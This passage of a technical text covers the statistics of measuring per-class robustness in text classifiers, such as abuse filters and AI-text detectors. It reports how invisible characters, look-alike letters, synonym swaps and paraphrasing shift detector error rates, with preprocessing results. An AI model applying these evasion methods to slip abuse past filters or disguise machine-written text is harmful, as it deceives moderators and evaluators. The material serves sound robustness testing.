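
Wang and colleagues average over all classes, but the distribution with the highest overall error rate may not have the highest error rate for a particular class. Suppose 𝒬 contains typing errors at every rate from 0 to 5% per character, with the same rate for all texts. At a prevalence of 0.29%, typing errors lower the word filter's overall error rate. The worst distribution overall would then be the one with no typing errors, where the miss rate is 10%. Minimizing robustness over abusive texts alone selects the 5% typing error rate, where the miss rate is 30%.

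### The estimator and its results on images

No one can search every possible distribution, so Wang and colleagues search among Gaussian mixtures, each a weighted combination of 3, 7 or 12 bell-shaped distributions. Small neural networks set the weights, centres and spreads, which in some versions depend on the image, its label or both. The estimator draws a low-resolution noise pattern from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and limits how much each colour value can change.

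The classifier stays fixed during fitting. The program adjusts the mixture to reduce the classifier's margin, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. It then draws new noise for test images that the classifier labels correctly without noise, and records how often the label stays correct.

For ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, the estimated robustness was 76.3% with a limit of 16/255. The corresponding figure was between 95.1% and 97.2% with ordinary random noise, depending on the distribution, about 3% under two short attacks, and 0% under a stronger one. The estimate also fell between the random-noise and attack figures for the other eleven combinations of classifier and dataset.

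The estimator does not necessarily find the most harmful distribution, so the true minimum robustness may be lower than the estimate. With seven components, a mixture that could depend on the image gave a robustness of 84.2%, and one that was the same for every image gave 73.3%. The true minimum cannot be higher for the first kind of mixture, because it includes the second as a special case. The fitting procedure must therefore have missed distributions more harmful than the one it found. Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that stronger dependence consistently lowers robustness.

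The restrictions on the noise also affect robustness. When the mixture depended only on the label, robustness was 64.9% with the enlargement step and 36.9% without it. Wang and colleagues excluded the version without the step from their main experiments because training it is unstable and takes a lot of computation.

Some ordinary disturbances can also reduce robustness below the estimate. Mild motion blur reduced ResNet18's robustness to 73.7%, compared with an estimate of 76.3%. On a harder dataset, robustness under blur was 33.8%, compared with an estimate of 53.2%. These results do not contradict the ordering, because blur may change colour values by more than the limit allows. But an operator who treated the estimate as the minimum robustness to expect in use would be too optimistic.

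### What a version for text would need

Zhao's survey lists fifteen entries on estimating robustness to random perturbations. Almost all concern image classifiers, and the only one that perturbs text tests text-to-image generators. Wang and colleagues' estimator can't be applied directly to text because it adds numbers to the input. A text version would need a family of edit distributions, which specify how many edits occur, where they fall, and which characters or words they introduce.

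In one simple family of perturbations, each character changes independently at a rate of up to 10%. The word filter misses abusive texts most often at the 10% rate, with a miss rate of 0.90 × (1 − 0.9⁵) + 0.10, or about 47%.

Another family contains every distribution within a total variation distance δ of an assumed one. Wang and colleagues use the fact that failure probabilities under two distributions this close differ by at most δ. If each text has a permitted alteration that causes an error, the highest failure probability is r_y(x) + δ, capped at 1. With δ = 0.1, the failure probability of an abusive text with a listed word rises from 0.226 to 0.326, and the miss rate from 30% to 39%. Calculating these values requires no search, but the tester has to justify the choice of δ.

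Data on real typists could supply a more realistic family of perturbations. *Simulating Errors in Touchscreen Typing* (2025) describes a simulated typist with parameters fitted to human typing speed, error rates and use of backspace. A tester could vary these parameters within the range seen in real users and look for the typist whose errors get the largest number of abusive texts past a filter.

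A program could also learn the distribution. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021), a table stores the probability of each vocabulary token at each position, and a program adjusts these probabilities until texts drawn from the table cause errors. Wang and colleagues use the same mathematical device to adjust the choice among mixture components. Because the table has a fixed number of positions, it can represent substitutions but not insertions or deletions. Without limits, the probabilities could concentrate on a single failing text, which would turn the test into a worst-case attack. One remedy would be to require each position to keep its original token at least 95% of the time.

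Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use a distribution for images that favours noise that is both small and harmful to the classifier. For text, a tester could start from a realistic kernel, multiply the probability of each altered text by exp(c · loss), and rescale the results to add up to one. Setting c = 0 leaves the kernel unchanged, and increasing c favours the most harmful alterations. Any such distribution would have to exclude alterations that change the true label, or it would tend to favour them.

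### Objections to both extremes

The accuracy of an average-case estimate depends on how closely the assumed distribution of perturbations matches the errors found in real use. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared two ways of inserting, deleting, substituting and swapping characters, only one of which took the keyboard layout into account. People generally judged the keyboard-based errors to be more natural, and language models were more robust to them, possibly because the models' training text contained similar errors. A test that ignored the keyboard layout would therefore have made the models look less robust to ordinary typing errors than they are.

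The distribution of alterations can also change in response to the filter. If one sender finds a spelling that gets through and others copy it, a rare alteration becomes common. An average error rate measured beforehand will then be too low, but a worst-case rate that already included the spelling will not change.

Worst-case figures may depend on texts that nobody would write. Rice and colleagues say that adversarial robustness can overstate the risk from regions of almost no probability, while random tests can miss small but important regions of high loss. Worst-case figures can also fail to distinguish between classifiers. The strongest attack in Wang and colleagues' main comparison reduced the robustness of all twelve classifiers to 0.02% or less, while the non-parametric estimates of their robustness ranged from 52% to 87%.

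A low worst-case risk is more informative than a high one. If the worst-case risk for a class is 5%, no distribution of alterations within the budget can raise that class's error rate above 5%, whereas accidental errors in the text might cause almost no failures even when the worst-case risk is 100%. However, a search alone can't establish that the risk is low.

Non-parametric robustness assumes a set of distributions instead of a single one. This suits a tester who knows roughly how people type but not the exact rates of their typing errors. The tester still has to justify the limits of the set, because widening it can move the result from the average case to the worst case.

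Testers can make their results useful to more than one kind of operator by recording an estimated failure probability for each text. From these values, they can estimate the average-case, tolerance-based and N-draw risks of each class, so one set of random alterations is enough for all three. The worst-case risk requires a separate search or a proof.

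## Estimating the risk of each class from samples

The perturbed risk R̃_y is an average over every text in a class and every alteration of each text, so testers have to estimate it from a sample. Two testers who follow the same procedure will get different figures by chance. An operator who sees a miss rate rise from 10% to 13% needs to know whether chance alone could explain the difference.

### Sampling texts, then alterations

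The basic procedure for class y is:

1. Draw n texts at random from the class.
2. Draw m independent alterations of each text from the kernel K_y.
3. Run the classifier on all nm altered texts, with its threshold unchanged.
4. For each text, compute the share of its m alterations that the classifier gets wrong.
5. Average these shares over the n texts.

The tester repeats the procedure for each class and keeps the results separate. The share of failures for a single text estimates its failure probability r_y(x), and the average over texts estimates R̃_y. On average the estimate is correct for any n and m, even m = 1, provided the n texts are a random sample of the class. If a tester collects abusive texts from those a filter has already flagged, the sample will contain too many that are easy to catch.

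The share for a randomly drawn text varies for two reasons. Some texts fail more often than others, and the variance of r_y(X) across the class is the between-text variance, σ²_between. The m alterations are also a matter of luck. A single result for a text with failure probability r has variance r(1 − r), and an average of m independent results has variance r(1 − r)/m. If σ²_within is the average of r(1 − r) over the class, the law of total variance gives σ²_between + σ²_within/m for the share of one text. Averaging over n independent texts divides this by n:

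variance of the estimate = σ²_between/n + σ²_within/(nm)

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests in which a language model answers each question several times. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise.

The standard error is the square root of this variance and indicates how far a typical estimate falls from the truth. In the listed-word example, 90% of abusive texts have a failure probability of 0.226 and 10% have a failure probability of 1, so R̃_1 is about 0.304. The two variances are:

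σ²_between = 0.90 × 0.226² + 0.10 × 1² − 0.304² ≈ 0.054

σ²_within = 0.90 × 0.226 × 0.774 ≈ 0.157

The table shows the standard error for several designs.

| Texts (n) | Alterations of each (m) | Runs of the classifier | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.033 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.021 |
| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 0.018 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.016 |
| 800 | 1 | 800 | 0.016 |
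| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.007 |

With 200 texts, the standard error cannot fall below about 0.016, however many alterations the tester draws. Altering 800 texts once each also gives a standard error of about 0.016.

The standard error is the standard deviation of the 200 texts' shares divided by √200, which gives 0.018. A common mistake is to treat the 4,000 results from these texts as independent trials, which gives 0.007, less than half the correct value. Miller found a larger discrepancy on a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the standard error was 1.34 points but treating the questions as independent gave 0.44.

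### More texts or more alterations

For a fixed number of classifier runs, it is always at least as good to use more texts and alter each one once. But a text that needs a human label may cost far more than an alteration that a program generates. If a text costs c_text and each alteration costs c_alt, the most precise design for a given budget has:

m = √[(c_text/c_alt) × (σ²_within/σ²_between)]

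For the word filter, this is about 1.7 if a text and an alteration cost the same, and about 17 if a text costs 100 times as much.

The best m also depends on how failures are spread over the texts. Both filters in the earlier example miss 10% of abusive texts on average. For the filter that misses every text 10% of the time, σ²_between is zero, so 20 alterations of each of 200 texts are as informative as one alteration of each of 4,000 texts. For the filter that always misses the same tenth of the texts, σ²_within is zero, so altering a text more than once adds no information.

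A small pilot test can estimate both variances, but the observed shares vary more than the failure probabilities do. With two alterations per text, the variance of the shares in the word-filter example is about 0.133, almost two and a half times the true σ²_between. Testing more texts does not remove this bias, so the tester has to subtract an estimate of σ²_within/m. The estimate of σ²_within is the average of share × (1 − share) × m/(m − 1) over the texts. In Wang's comparison of language models on mathematics problems, with five answers per problem, the typical error in the estimated data variance without this correction was 70%, even with 2,000 problems.

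The tolerance-based risk has a similar bias. The word filter fails on 10% of abusive texts at a tolerance of 25%, because a text with a listed word has a failure probability of 22.6%, which is within the tolerance. With 20 alterations, however, such a text has a 29% chance of producing six or more errors, which would make it appear to exceed the tolerance. The estimated risk would then average about 36%, however many texts the tester used. With 1,000 alterations per text, it would average about 13%. The ten-draw risk needs fewer alterations. If m is at least 10, the tester can calculate the chance that ten of a text's m results, picked at random without repeats, include an error. Averaging this chance over the texts gives an unbiased estimate.

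### Confidence intervals, and what zero errors mean

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate. It fails badly when errors are rare. If a classifier makes no errors in the test, the estimated standard error is zero, and the interval contains only 0%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper on small tests of language models, found by simulation that nominal 95% intervals of this kind contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions.

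The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the approximation by using exact binomial probabilities. Its upper limit is the error rate at which the observed number of errors or fewer would have a probability of 2.5%, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would have that probability. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the approximate Wilson interval because the exact interval is usually wider than necessary. For a safety claim, an interval that is too wide is less harmful than one that is too narrow.

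Suppose that a filter catches all of 300 independently drawn abusive texts, each altered once. A tester who only wants an upper limit can solve:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

The solution is p ≈ 1.0%, so a miss rate of 1% would still produce a perfect result about one time in twenty. The two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit, 1.2%, because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error on each side.

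Even this modest result requires many labels for a rare class. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, finding 300 of them by random sampling means labelling about 103,000 tweets. A typical random sample of 1,000 contains only three hateful tweets, and catching all three is compatible with a miss rate of up to 63%. Benign tweets are easy to collect, but the operator needs a much tighter limit on their error rate, because even a false positive rate of 1% would make most flags wrong.

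The 300 trials must also be independent. If they consist of 20 alterations of each of 15 texts, the upper limit rises to 18%, because the filter may fail consistently on a kind of text not included in the 15.

Stopping rules matter too. The usual intervals assume that the tester chose the number of trials in advance, and someone who keeps sampling until the interval looks good will be wrong more often than 5% of the time. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, address this for random alterations of a single image. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any independent results between 0 and 1:

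|estimate − true value| ≤ √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)], with probability at least 1 − δ

Here n is the number of independent alterations. With δ = 0.05 and n = 300, the margin is 7.8 percentage points. An adaptive inequality replaces this bound and remains valid no matter when the tester stops. At 300 trials, its margin is about three-quarters wider. When there are no errors, both margins are far looser than the exact binomial limit, because they do not narrow as the error rate approaches zero.

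### Resampling whole texts

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data. The tester draws n texts from the original n with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculates the risk. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form an interval. The bootstrap is useful for measures with no simple formula for the standard error, such as AUROC.

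When the program draws a text, it has to keep all of that text's alterations. Resampling the 4,000 results individually would reproduce the false standard error of 0.007. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, likewise resamples whole questions in a test that asks each one in six wordings, because answers to different wordings of the same question are correlated. If a test set contains several messages from each sender, the tester should resample senders. In a class-by-class evaluation, the tester also resamples each class separately, so that the number of abusive texts stays the same in every repetition.

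The bootstrap resamples only the original test results, so if they contain no errors, every resample will contain none, and the interval will again shrink to zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples even with 10,000 resamples.

### Comparing each text with its own altered versions

A tester can usually measure the increase R̃_y − R_y much more precisely by testing the same texts clean and altered than by comparing separate samples of clean and altered texts. For each text, the tester subtracts the clean result (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) from the share of its alterations that the classifier gets wrong, then averages the differences.

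In the word-filter example, the true increase is 20.4 percentage points. Estimating it from two separate samples of 200 texts, with 20 alterations of each text in the altered sample, gives a standard error of 2.8 points. Using the same 200 texts in both conditions reduces the standard error to 0.8 points. Most of the variation between samples comes from abusive texts without a listed word. The filter misses these texts both before and after the alteration, so their paired difference is zero. Pairing also makes extra alterations more useful, because it cuts the between-text variance from 0.054 to 0.005.

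If each text is altered only once, only the texts whose result changes contribute to the change in error rate. Suppose that, of 200 texts, 12 go from correctly classified to misclassified and 3 go the other way. The error rate rises by (12 − 3)/200, or 4.5 percentage points, which is about (12 − 3)/√(12 + 3), or 2.3, standard errors above zero. A difference this large would arise about 2% of the time if the alteration were equally likely to help or harm. Wang shows that this calculation, known as the sign test, agrees closely with a paired bootstrap in large samples.

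When two classifiers label exactly the same altered texts, an unusually damaging set of typing errors is likely to harm both, so some of the random variation cancels out when their error rates are compared. A search-based attack produces different alterations for each classifier, so the tester can pair the results only by original text. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, handles both paired comparisons and repeated sampling of the same item.

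### Fixing the threshold before the test

A class's error rate depends on the threshold, so the tester needs to set the threshold before looking at any altered text. To aim for a false positive rate of 1%, the tester can score a set of clean negative texts and choose a threshold that 1% of them exceed. Because this choice fixes the rate at 1% on that set, the tester needs a second set of clean negative texts to check whether the rate is close to 1% on new data.

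The calibration set has to be large, since the threshold depends on its few highest scores. With 1,000 calibration texts, a threshold at the tenth-highest score will have an actual false positive rate between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. With 100 texts and a threshold at the highest score, the 95% range is from almost zero to 3.6%. A bootstrap can include this uncertainty if it resamples the clean calibration texts and recalculates the threshold each time, as Shill and Nandi do.

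A numerical example shows how much setting a new threshold for each perturbation can hide. Suppose that the scores of benign and abusive texts are normally distributed with means of 0 and 3, respectively, and a standard deviation of 1, and that a perturbation adds 1 to every score.

| Test | Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts | 2.33 | 1.0% | 25.0% |
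| Altered texts, same threshold | 2.33 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Altered texts, new threshold | 3.33 | 1.0% | 25.0% |

The new threshold makes the alteration look harmless, although a deployed filter would flag nine times as many benign texts. Shill and Nandi criticize DetectRL, a benchmark for detectors of AI-written text, for this reason. DetectRL selects the threshold on the evaluation set for each condition, to maximize the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Refitted thresholds do, however, show whether the scores still separate the classes after an alteration.

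### Importance sampling for very rare failures

Ordinary sampling becomes impractical when a text's failure probability is tiny. Suppose an abusive text contains three five-letter words from a filter's blocklist, and a careful typist alters each character with probability 0.001. The filter misses the text only if the typist alters all three words, which has a probability of (1 − 0.999⁵)³, or about 1.2 in ten million. Estimating this with a standard error of 10% of its value would take about 800 million draws. Such small probabilities matter when a service handles billions of messages or a sender's program can retry indefinitely.

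Importance sampling draws from a different kernel, Q, that produces failures more often, and then corrects for the difference. For a text x from class y:

r_y(x) = Σ_x' Q(x'|x) · [K_y(x'|x)/Q(x'|x)] · 1[f(x') ≠ y]

The tester draws alterations from Q, weights each error by K_y/Q and each correct answer by zero, and averages the weights. The average is unbiased if Q can produce every failing alteration that K_y can.

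In the example, Q could alter each of the 15 letters in the listed words with probability 0.2 and every other letter at the typist's error rate of 0.001. About 30% of the draws would then get past the filter. In a listed word, each altered letter multiplies the draw's weight by 0.001/0.2, and each intact letter multiplies it by 0.999/0.8. About 1,300 of these draws would give the same precision as 800 million draws at the typist's error rate.

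A poor choice of Q can be worse than ordinary sampling. If Q altered all 100 characters with probability 0.2, the 85 irrelevant characters would make the weights vary enormously, and the same precision would take about 200 billion draws. A small sample would probably miss the few draws with very large weights and give much too low an estimate. A tester should be suspicious if a few weights make up most of the average.

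For a real classifier, nobody knows in advance which characters or words matter. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, find them using gradients. Their task was to estimate how often random input would make a small language model choose a particular next token. One of their methods gives each possible input token w at position i the probability:

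Q_i(w) ∝ K_i(w) · exp(s_i(w)/T)

Here K_i(w) is the token's original probability, s_i(w) estimates how much the token raises the score of the rare output, and T controls how strongly the method favours tokens that raise it. A second method changes one token at a time, which lets it find combinations of tokens that matter only together. The tests of both methods covered outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and used 65,536 runs of the model per estimate. Both methods beat ordinary sampling. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

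To apply the method to a text classifier, a tester would replace the score of the rare output with the score of the wrong label. Insertions and deletions make the weight harder to calculate from the finished text, because several sets of edits can produce the same text. For example, deleting either "e" turns "free" into "fre". Calculating the weight from the list of edits is easier. For back-translation, the probability K_y(x'|x) is usually impossible to calculate, so the weights are unavailable.

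### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare failure into a series of more common steps. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted the method to neural networks. It needs a number that shows how close an altered input is to causing an error. For an abusive text, this could be the threshold minus the classifier's score. The algorithm then runs as follows:

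1. Draw N alterations of the text from the kernel.
2. Set a level that a chosen share of them reach, such as the closest 10%. If that level would lie beyond the point of error, use the point of error.
3. Record the exact share that reach the level, and discard the others.
4. Copy the survivors at random until there are N again.
5. Make a series of small random changes to each copy, rejecting any change that takes it back below the level.
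6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches the point of error, then multiply the recorded shares.

For example, a failure probability of 3 in ten million might take six levels with a share of 10% each and a final level with a share of 30%. If no failure exists, the level may never reach the point of error, so the program stops and reports zero when the product of the shares falls below a chosen minimum.

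The changes in step 5 have to preserve the kernel's probabilities among the alterations above the level. The Metropolis-Hastings rule does this by accepting a permitted change from u to v with probability:

min{1, [K_y(v|x) · g(u|v)] / [K_y(u|x) · g(v|u)]}

where g(v|u) is the probability of proposing v from u.

Webb and colleagues tried the method on 500 safety properties of a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of these could fail. Splitting found failures for all 172, while ordinary sampling missed eight even with ten billion draws. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for ordinary sampling.

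Their inputs were lists of numbers, which the program could change by tiny amounts, but text needs a different kind of move in step 5. If typing errors at different positions are independent, the program can pick a position at random and redraw the error there from the original kernel. It then always accepts the new text if that text stays above the level. For a language model's paraphrase, the program could regenerate the text from a random token onwards, with a correction if the length changes.

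Ties between scores cause another problem. The estimate is unbiased only if the small changes produce perfect samples of the texts above each level and the scores have a continuous distribution, which rules out ties. A text has finitely many alterations of a given length, and many may have the same score. The word filter is an extreme case, because it returns only "flag" or "pass", which leaves no intermediate level. If the score were instead the number of listed words broken, the example above would have three steps, with probabilities of about 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.17%. These are much easier to estimate than 1.2 in ten million, although the tester could no longer choose a share of 10%.

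Importance sampling and splitting both produce examples of failures, which people should check because alterations that change the true class may make up a large share of very rare "errors". The methods also improve only the estimate for each individual text. If one abusive text in a thousand fails half of the time and the others never fail, the class's risk is 0.05%, but a sample of 200 abusive texts has an 82% chance of containing no text that can fail. The estimated risk would then be zero, however precise the estimate for each text.

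### Why a search gives only a lower estimate of the worst case

If a search-based attack succeeds with an alteration that is within the budget and preserves the label, the text counts toward the worst-case risk W_y. A failed search does not prove that the text is safe, so the attack's success rate, counting texts that the classifier already gets wrong as successes, is a lower estimate of W_y.

The confidence interval around an attack's success rate accounts only for the random sampling of texts. If an attack succeeds on 60 of 100 abusive texts, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 50% to 70%. The lower limit is also a valid lower limit for the worst-case risk. The upper limit applies only to that attack, and the worst-case risk could still be 100%.

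Testers can raise the lower estimate by running several attacks and counting a text as a failure if any of them succeeds. They can also count a text as a failure if any of its m random alterations causes an error. An upper limit below 100% requires proving, for at least some of the texts, that no permitted alteration causes an error.

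## Why one class suffers more than the other

A classifier misclassifies an altered text when the text's score falls on the wrong side of the threshold. The increase in a class's error rate therefore depends on how far its scores move, in which direction, and how many of them started near the threshold.

### How a shift in scores becomes a change in errors

In the earlier filter example, benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and abusive scores follow one with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign texts and misses 25% of abusive ones. The table shows the error rates at that threshold after an alteration raises or lowers scores by 1.

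| Scores that move | Benign texts flagged | Abusive texts missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 25.0% | 0.983 |
| Both classes, up | 9.2% | 4.7% | 0.983 |
| Both classes, down | 0.04% | 62.8% | 0.983 |
| Abusive only, up | 1.0% | 4.7% | 0.998 |
| Abusive only, down | 1.0% | 62.8% | 0.921 |
| Benign only, up | 9.2% | 25.0% | 0.921 |

If all scores move by the same amount, every pair of texts keeps its order, so AUROC cannot change. But the upward shift multiplies false positives by nine, and with the downward shift the filter misses most abusive texts. If only the scores of abusive texts rise, AUROC improves, and a tester who altered only those texts would conclude that the alteration helps the filter.

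In general, let d_0 and d_1 be the shifts of the benign and abusive scores, and let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Then:

R̃_0 = 1 − Φ(t − d_0)

R̃_1 = Φ(t − 3 − d_1)

AUROC = Φ((3 + d_1 − d_0)/√2)

The error rate of each class depends on how far the perturbation shifts that class's scores. AUROC depends only on the difference between the two shifts, so it cannot be used to detect a shift that both classes share.

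A small shift changes each class's error rate in proportion to how densely that class's scores lie at the threshold. In this example, abusive scores are about 12 times as dense there as benign scores, so adding 0.1 to every score cuts the miss rate by about 3.1 percentage points and raises the false positive rate by only 0.3 points. But 0.3 points is almost a third of the original false positive rate, and the rate rises faster as the bulk of the benign scores approaches the threshold. After a shift of 2.33, the filter flags half of all benign texts.

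Changing the source of the text can shift a classifier's scores in the same way as altering the text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) trained the language model DeBERTa to detect machine-written answers in the question-and-answer collection HC3, then tested it on another, ELI5. Machine-written answers scored close to 1 on both, but the average score of human answers rose from 0.22 on HC3 to 0.85 on ELI5. AUROC fell only from 0.99 to 0.88, while accuracy fell from 89% to 57%. If the ELI5 test had equal numbers of both classes and the detector caught nearly all the machine-written answers, it must have flagged about 85% of the human ones.

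### Altering one class or both

A one-sided evaluation alters the test texts of one class and leaves the other class clean. La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Luminol-AIDetect*, altered only machine-written texts, so each detector's false positive rate was the same under all eleven attacks, and they left it out of the results table. Their own detector shuffles a text's sentences and compares how predictable the text is before and after. It missed only 0.2% of machine-written texts with invisible characters. The characters may not affect the detector, or it may flag any text that contains them, including a student's own essay, and the published figures fit both explanations.

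A two-sided evaluation alters texts from both classes. Shill and Nandi ran one on all nine of their detectors of AI-written text. They took 1,440 human-written and 720 machine-written documents from RAID, spread evenly over eight kinds of writing. RAID is a benchmark that supplies eleven altered versions of each text. They took the same numbers from DetectRL, which covers four other kinds of writing, and used six of DetectRL's attacks plus RAID's method of inserting invisible characters.

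Each detector's threshold was set on clean human documents alone to give a false positive rate of about 1%, so any large rise in false positives comes from the alterations.

Each attack has two AUROC scores. The one-sided score compares the distribution of altered machine text (P̃_1) with that of clean human text (P_0). The two-sided score compares P̃_1 with the distribution of altered human text (P̃_0).

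Across 162 pairs of nine detectors and eighteen attacks, one-sided AUROC rose in 39 pairs, significantly in 31. Two-sided AUROC did not rise significantly in any pair and fell significantly in 93. This is unsurprising because the attacks follow the same rule for human and machine text, so by the data-processing inequality they cannot make the two easier for an ideal detector to separate. An imperfect detector could still improve.

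The table shows some of the pairs from RAID. RADAR and RoBERTa are the two trained classifiers.

| Detector and alteration | AUROC: clean | One-sided | Two-sided | Altered human texts flagged | Machine texts missed: clean | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% | 79% | 5% |
| Binoculars, invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% | 26% | 20% |
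| Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2, look-alikes | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.45 | 70% | 62% | 39% |
| RADAR, invisible characters | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0% | 76% | 100% |
| RoBERTa, invisible characters | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0% | 77% | 100% |
| Binoculars, paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% | 26% | 32% |
| Binoculars, synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% | 26% | 70% |

The log-likelihood detector scores a text by the average probability of its words. It flags nearly every text that contains invisible characters, whether human or machine, so it seems almost perfect if only the machine texts are considered. Fast-DetectGPT, which measures how much more probable a text is than slight variations of it, did even worse with look-alike letters when it used the small model GPT-2. It flagged 70% of the altered human texts and only 61% of the altered machine texts.

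RADAR's result is misleading in a different way, because its one-sided AUROC rose to 0.96 while its detection rate fell to zero. The altered machine texts must have scored above most clean human texts but below the threshold, which only the top 1% of clean human texts exceed. The failure is visible only in the miss rate at that fixed threshold, not in the AUROC or the false positive rate.

The same invisible characters thus made some detectors flag almost every text and others flag none. To see why, Shill and Nandi measured how far each class moves. For a class C and an attack a, with x_a the altered version of x, the shift is:

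Δ_a(C) = average over x in C of [S(x_a) − S(x)] / (average machine score − average human score)

Each shift is divided by the gap between the two classes on clean text, so a shift of +1 moves a class toward "machine-written" by the whole gap. Invisible characters moved human text by +2.3 and machine text by +1.4, which leaves a gap of 1 + 1.4 − 2.3, or 0.1 times the original. A tester who alters only the machine text measures a gap of 1 + 1.4, or 2.4 times the original.

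A better language model inside the detector greatly increased its errors on altered human texts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 2% of human texts containing invisible characters when it used GPT-Neo. Shill and Nandi reran it with the larger pair of Falcon models that its developers recommend. It then separated clean texts slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.854 instead of 0.828, but it flagged 99.9% of the altered human texts.

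Milder edits behaved like small shifts in the example. Changing capitals, spelling, numbers, articles or spacing in RAID never caused a detector to flag more than 2% of human texts, but it often raised the miss rate. Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-2, for instance, missed 62% of clean machine texts and 85% of those with altered capitals. At a threshold that only 1% of human texts exceed, most human texts score far below the threshold and many machine texts score close to it, so only a large shift pushes most human texts over it.

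Shortening a text can also change the error rates of the two classes by different amounts. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to 50 words, Fast-DetectGPT detected 32% of the machine texts, down from 72%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. RADAR detected 74%, up from 24%, but it also flagged 61% of the 50-word human texts.

These figures come from English documents collected by 2024, and the miss rates depend heavily on which models wrote the machine texts. Binoculars ranked ChatGPT's clean output perfectly against human writing, but its AUROC was 0.43 on randomly sampled text from MPT, an older model. That gap is three times the drop caused by the most damaging attack on Binoculars. A miss rate for "machine-written text" is therefore an average over a particular mixture of models, and a different mixture would change it even without any perturbation.

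### What cleaning the text restores

Shill and Nandi measured how much of this damage preprocessing can undo. They removed invisible characters, used a table of 47 pairs to replace look-alikes with the letters they imitate, collapsed repeated spaces, and applied NFKC, a standard Unicode conversion that turns variant forms of a character into the plain one. They kept the thresholds from the clean texts.

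Removing invisible characters restored 97% of the affected documents exactly. All nine detectors returned to their clean detection rates, and the log-likelihood detector's false positive rate fell from 98.5% to 1.0%. Collapsing extra spaces brought detection of the affected texts back to 90–100% of its clean level. For look-alike letters in RAID, the range was 86–104%.

The result for look-alikes depends on how well the table matches the attack. The small table of 47 pairs reversed 99% of the substitutions in RAID but only 62% of those in DetectRL. Unicode's full list, which has 1,861 such mappings to basic letters and symbols, reversed 98% of DetectRL's substitutions. But it also altered 15% of the clean RAID documents, compared with 3% for the small table, and raised the false positive rate on clean human text for four of the nine detectors. Some of its mappings introduce errors, such as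 turning a look-alike of capital I into a lower-case l.

Cleaning does not undo synonym substitution, because the new words are ordinary words. A program that changed "begin" back to "start" would also change every text whose author chose "begin". When the attack replaced about a fifth of the words in a typical document, Binoculars missed 70% of machine texts, up from 26%.

The attack affects detectors that rely on word probabilities most. Replacing words with synonyms usually lowers the probability of a machine-written text and makes it look more human, while human writing has fewer highly probable words to replace. With Binoculars, the attack moved machine text by −0.74 of the clean gap and human text by −0.30. Machine text moved more than twice as far as human text on only two of Shill and Nandi's seven probability-based detectors, although they describe the effect in those terms. For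 log-likelihood, the shifts were −0.93 for machine text and −0.77 for human text. The trained classifiers' scores barely moved, but these classifiers had already missed about three-quarters of the clean machine texts.

The one-sided AUROC, which compares attacked machine text with clean human text, exaggerates the harm to the ranking here. Binoculars' AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.67 against clean human text, but only to 0.80 when the human text had the same kind of substitutions. Its false positive rate fell to almost zero because the substitutions lower the scores of both human and machine text. The attack therefore helps people who pass off machine text as their own, and human writers who use unusual synonyms are less likely to be falsely flagged.

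More aggressive preprocessing can remove the difference between classes that it is meant to preserve. Because paraphrasing tended to make text look more machine-written, Shill and Nandi tried paraphrasing every document five times before scoring it with Fast-DetectGPT. The average score fell from 4.56 to −0.50 for machine texts and from −0.24 to −1.68 for human texts. The paraphraser had imposed its own style on both classes, so the gap between them shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, and AUROC on clean documents dropped from 0.95 to 0.81.

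### Rewriting by a language model

Paraphrasing can make one kind of classifier flag more human texts as machine-written and another kind miss more machine texts. *Relational Over-Regularization* (Park and Kim, 2026) compared eleven detectors on clean text and seven on human and machine texts paraphrased by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper's own detector, which looks for unusual patterns of similarity between sentences, flagged 1.6% of clean human texts. After paraphrasing, it flagged 88% of the human texts and missed 1.2% of the machine texts.

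This did not show in the accuracy, which was still 90.6% because few of the rewritten texts were from the human class. The three published rates are consistent only if human texts made up about 9% of the test. With equal numbers of both classes, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 55%.

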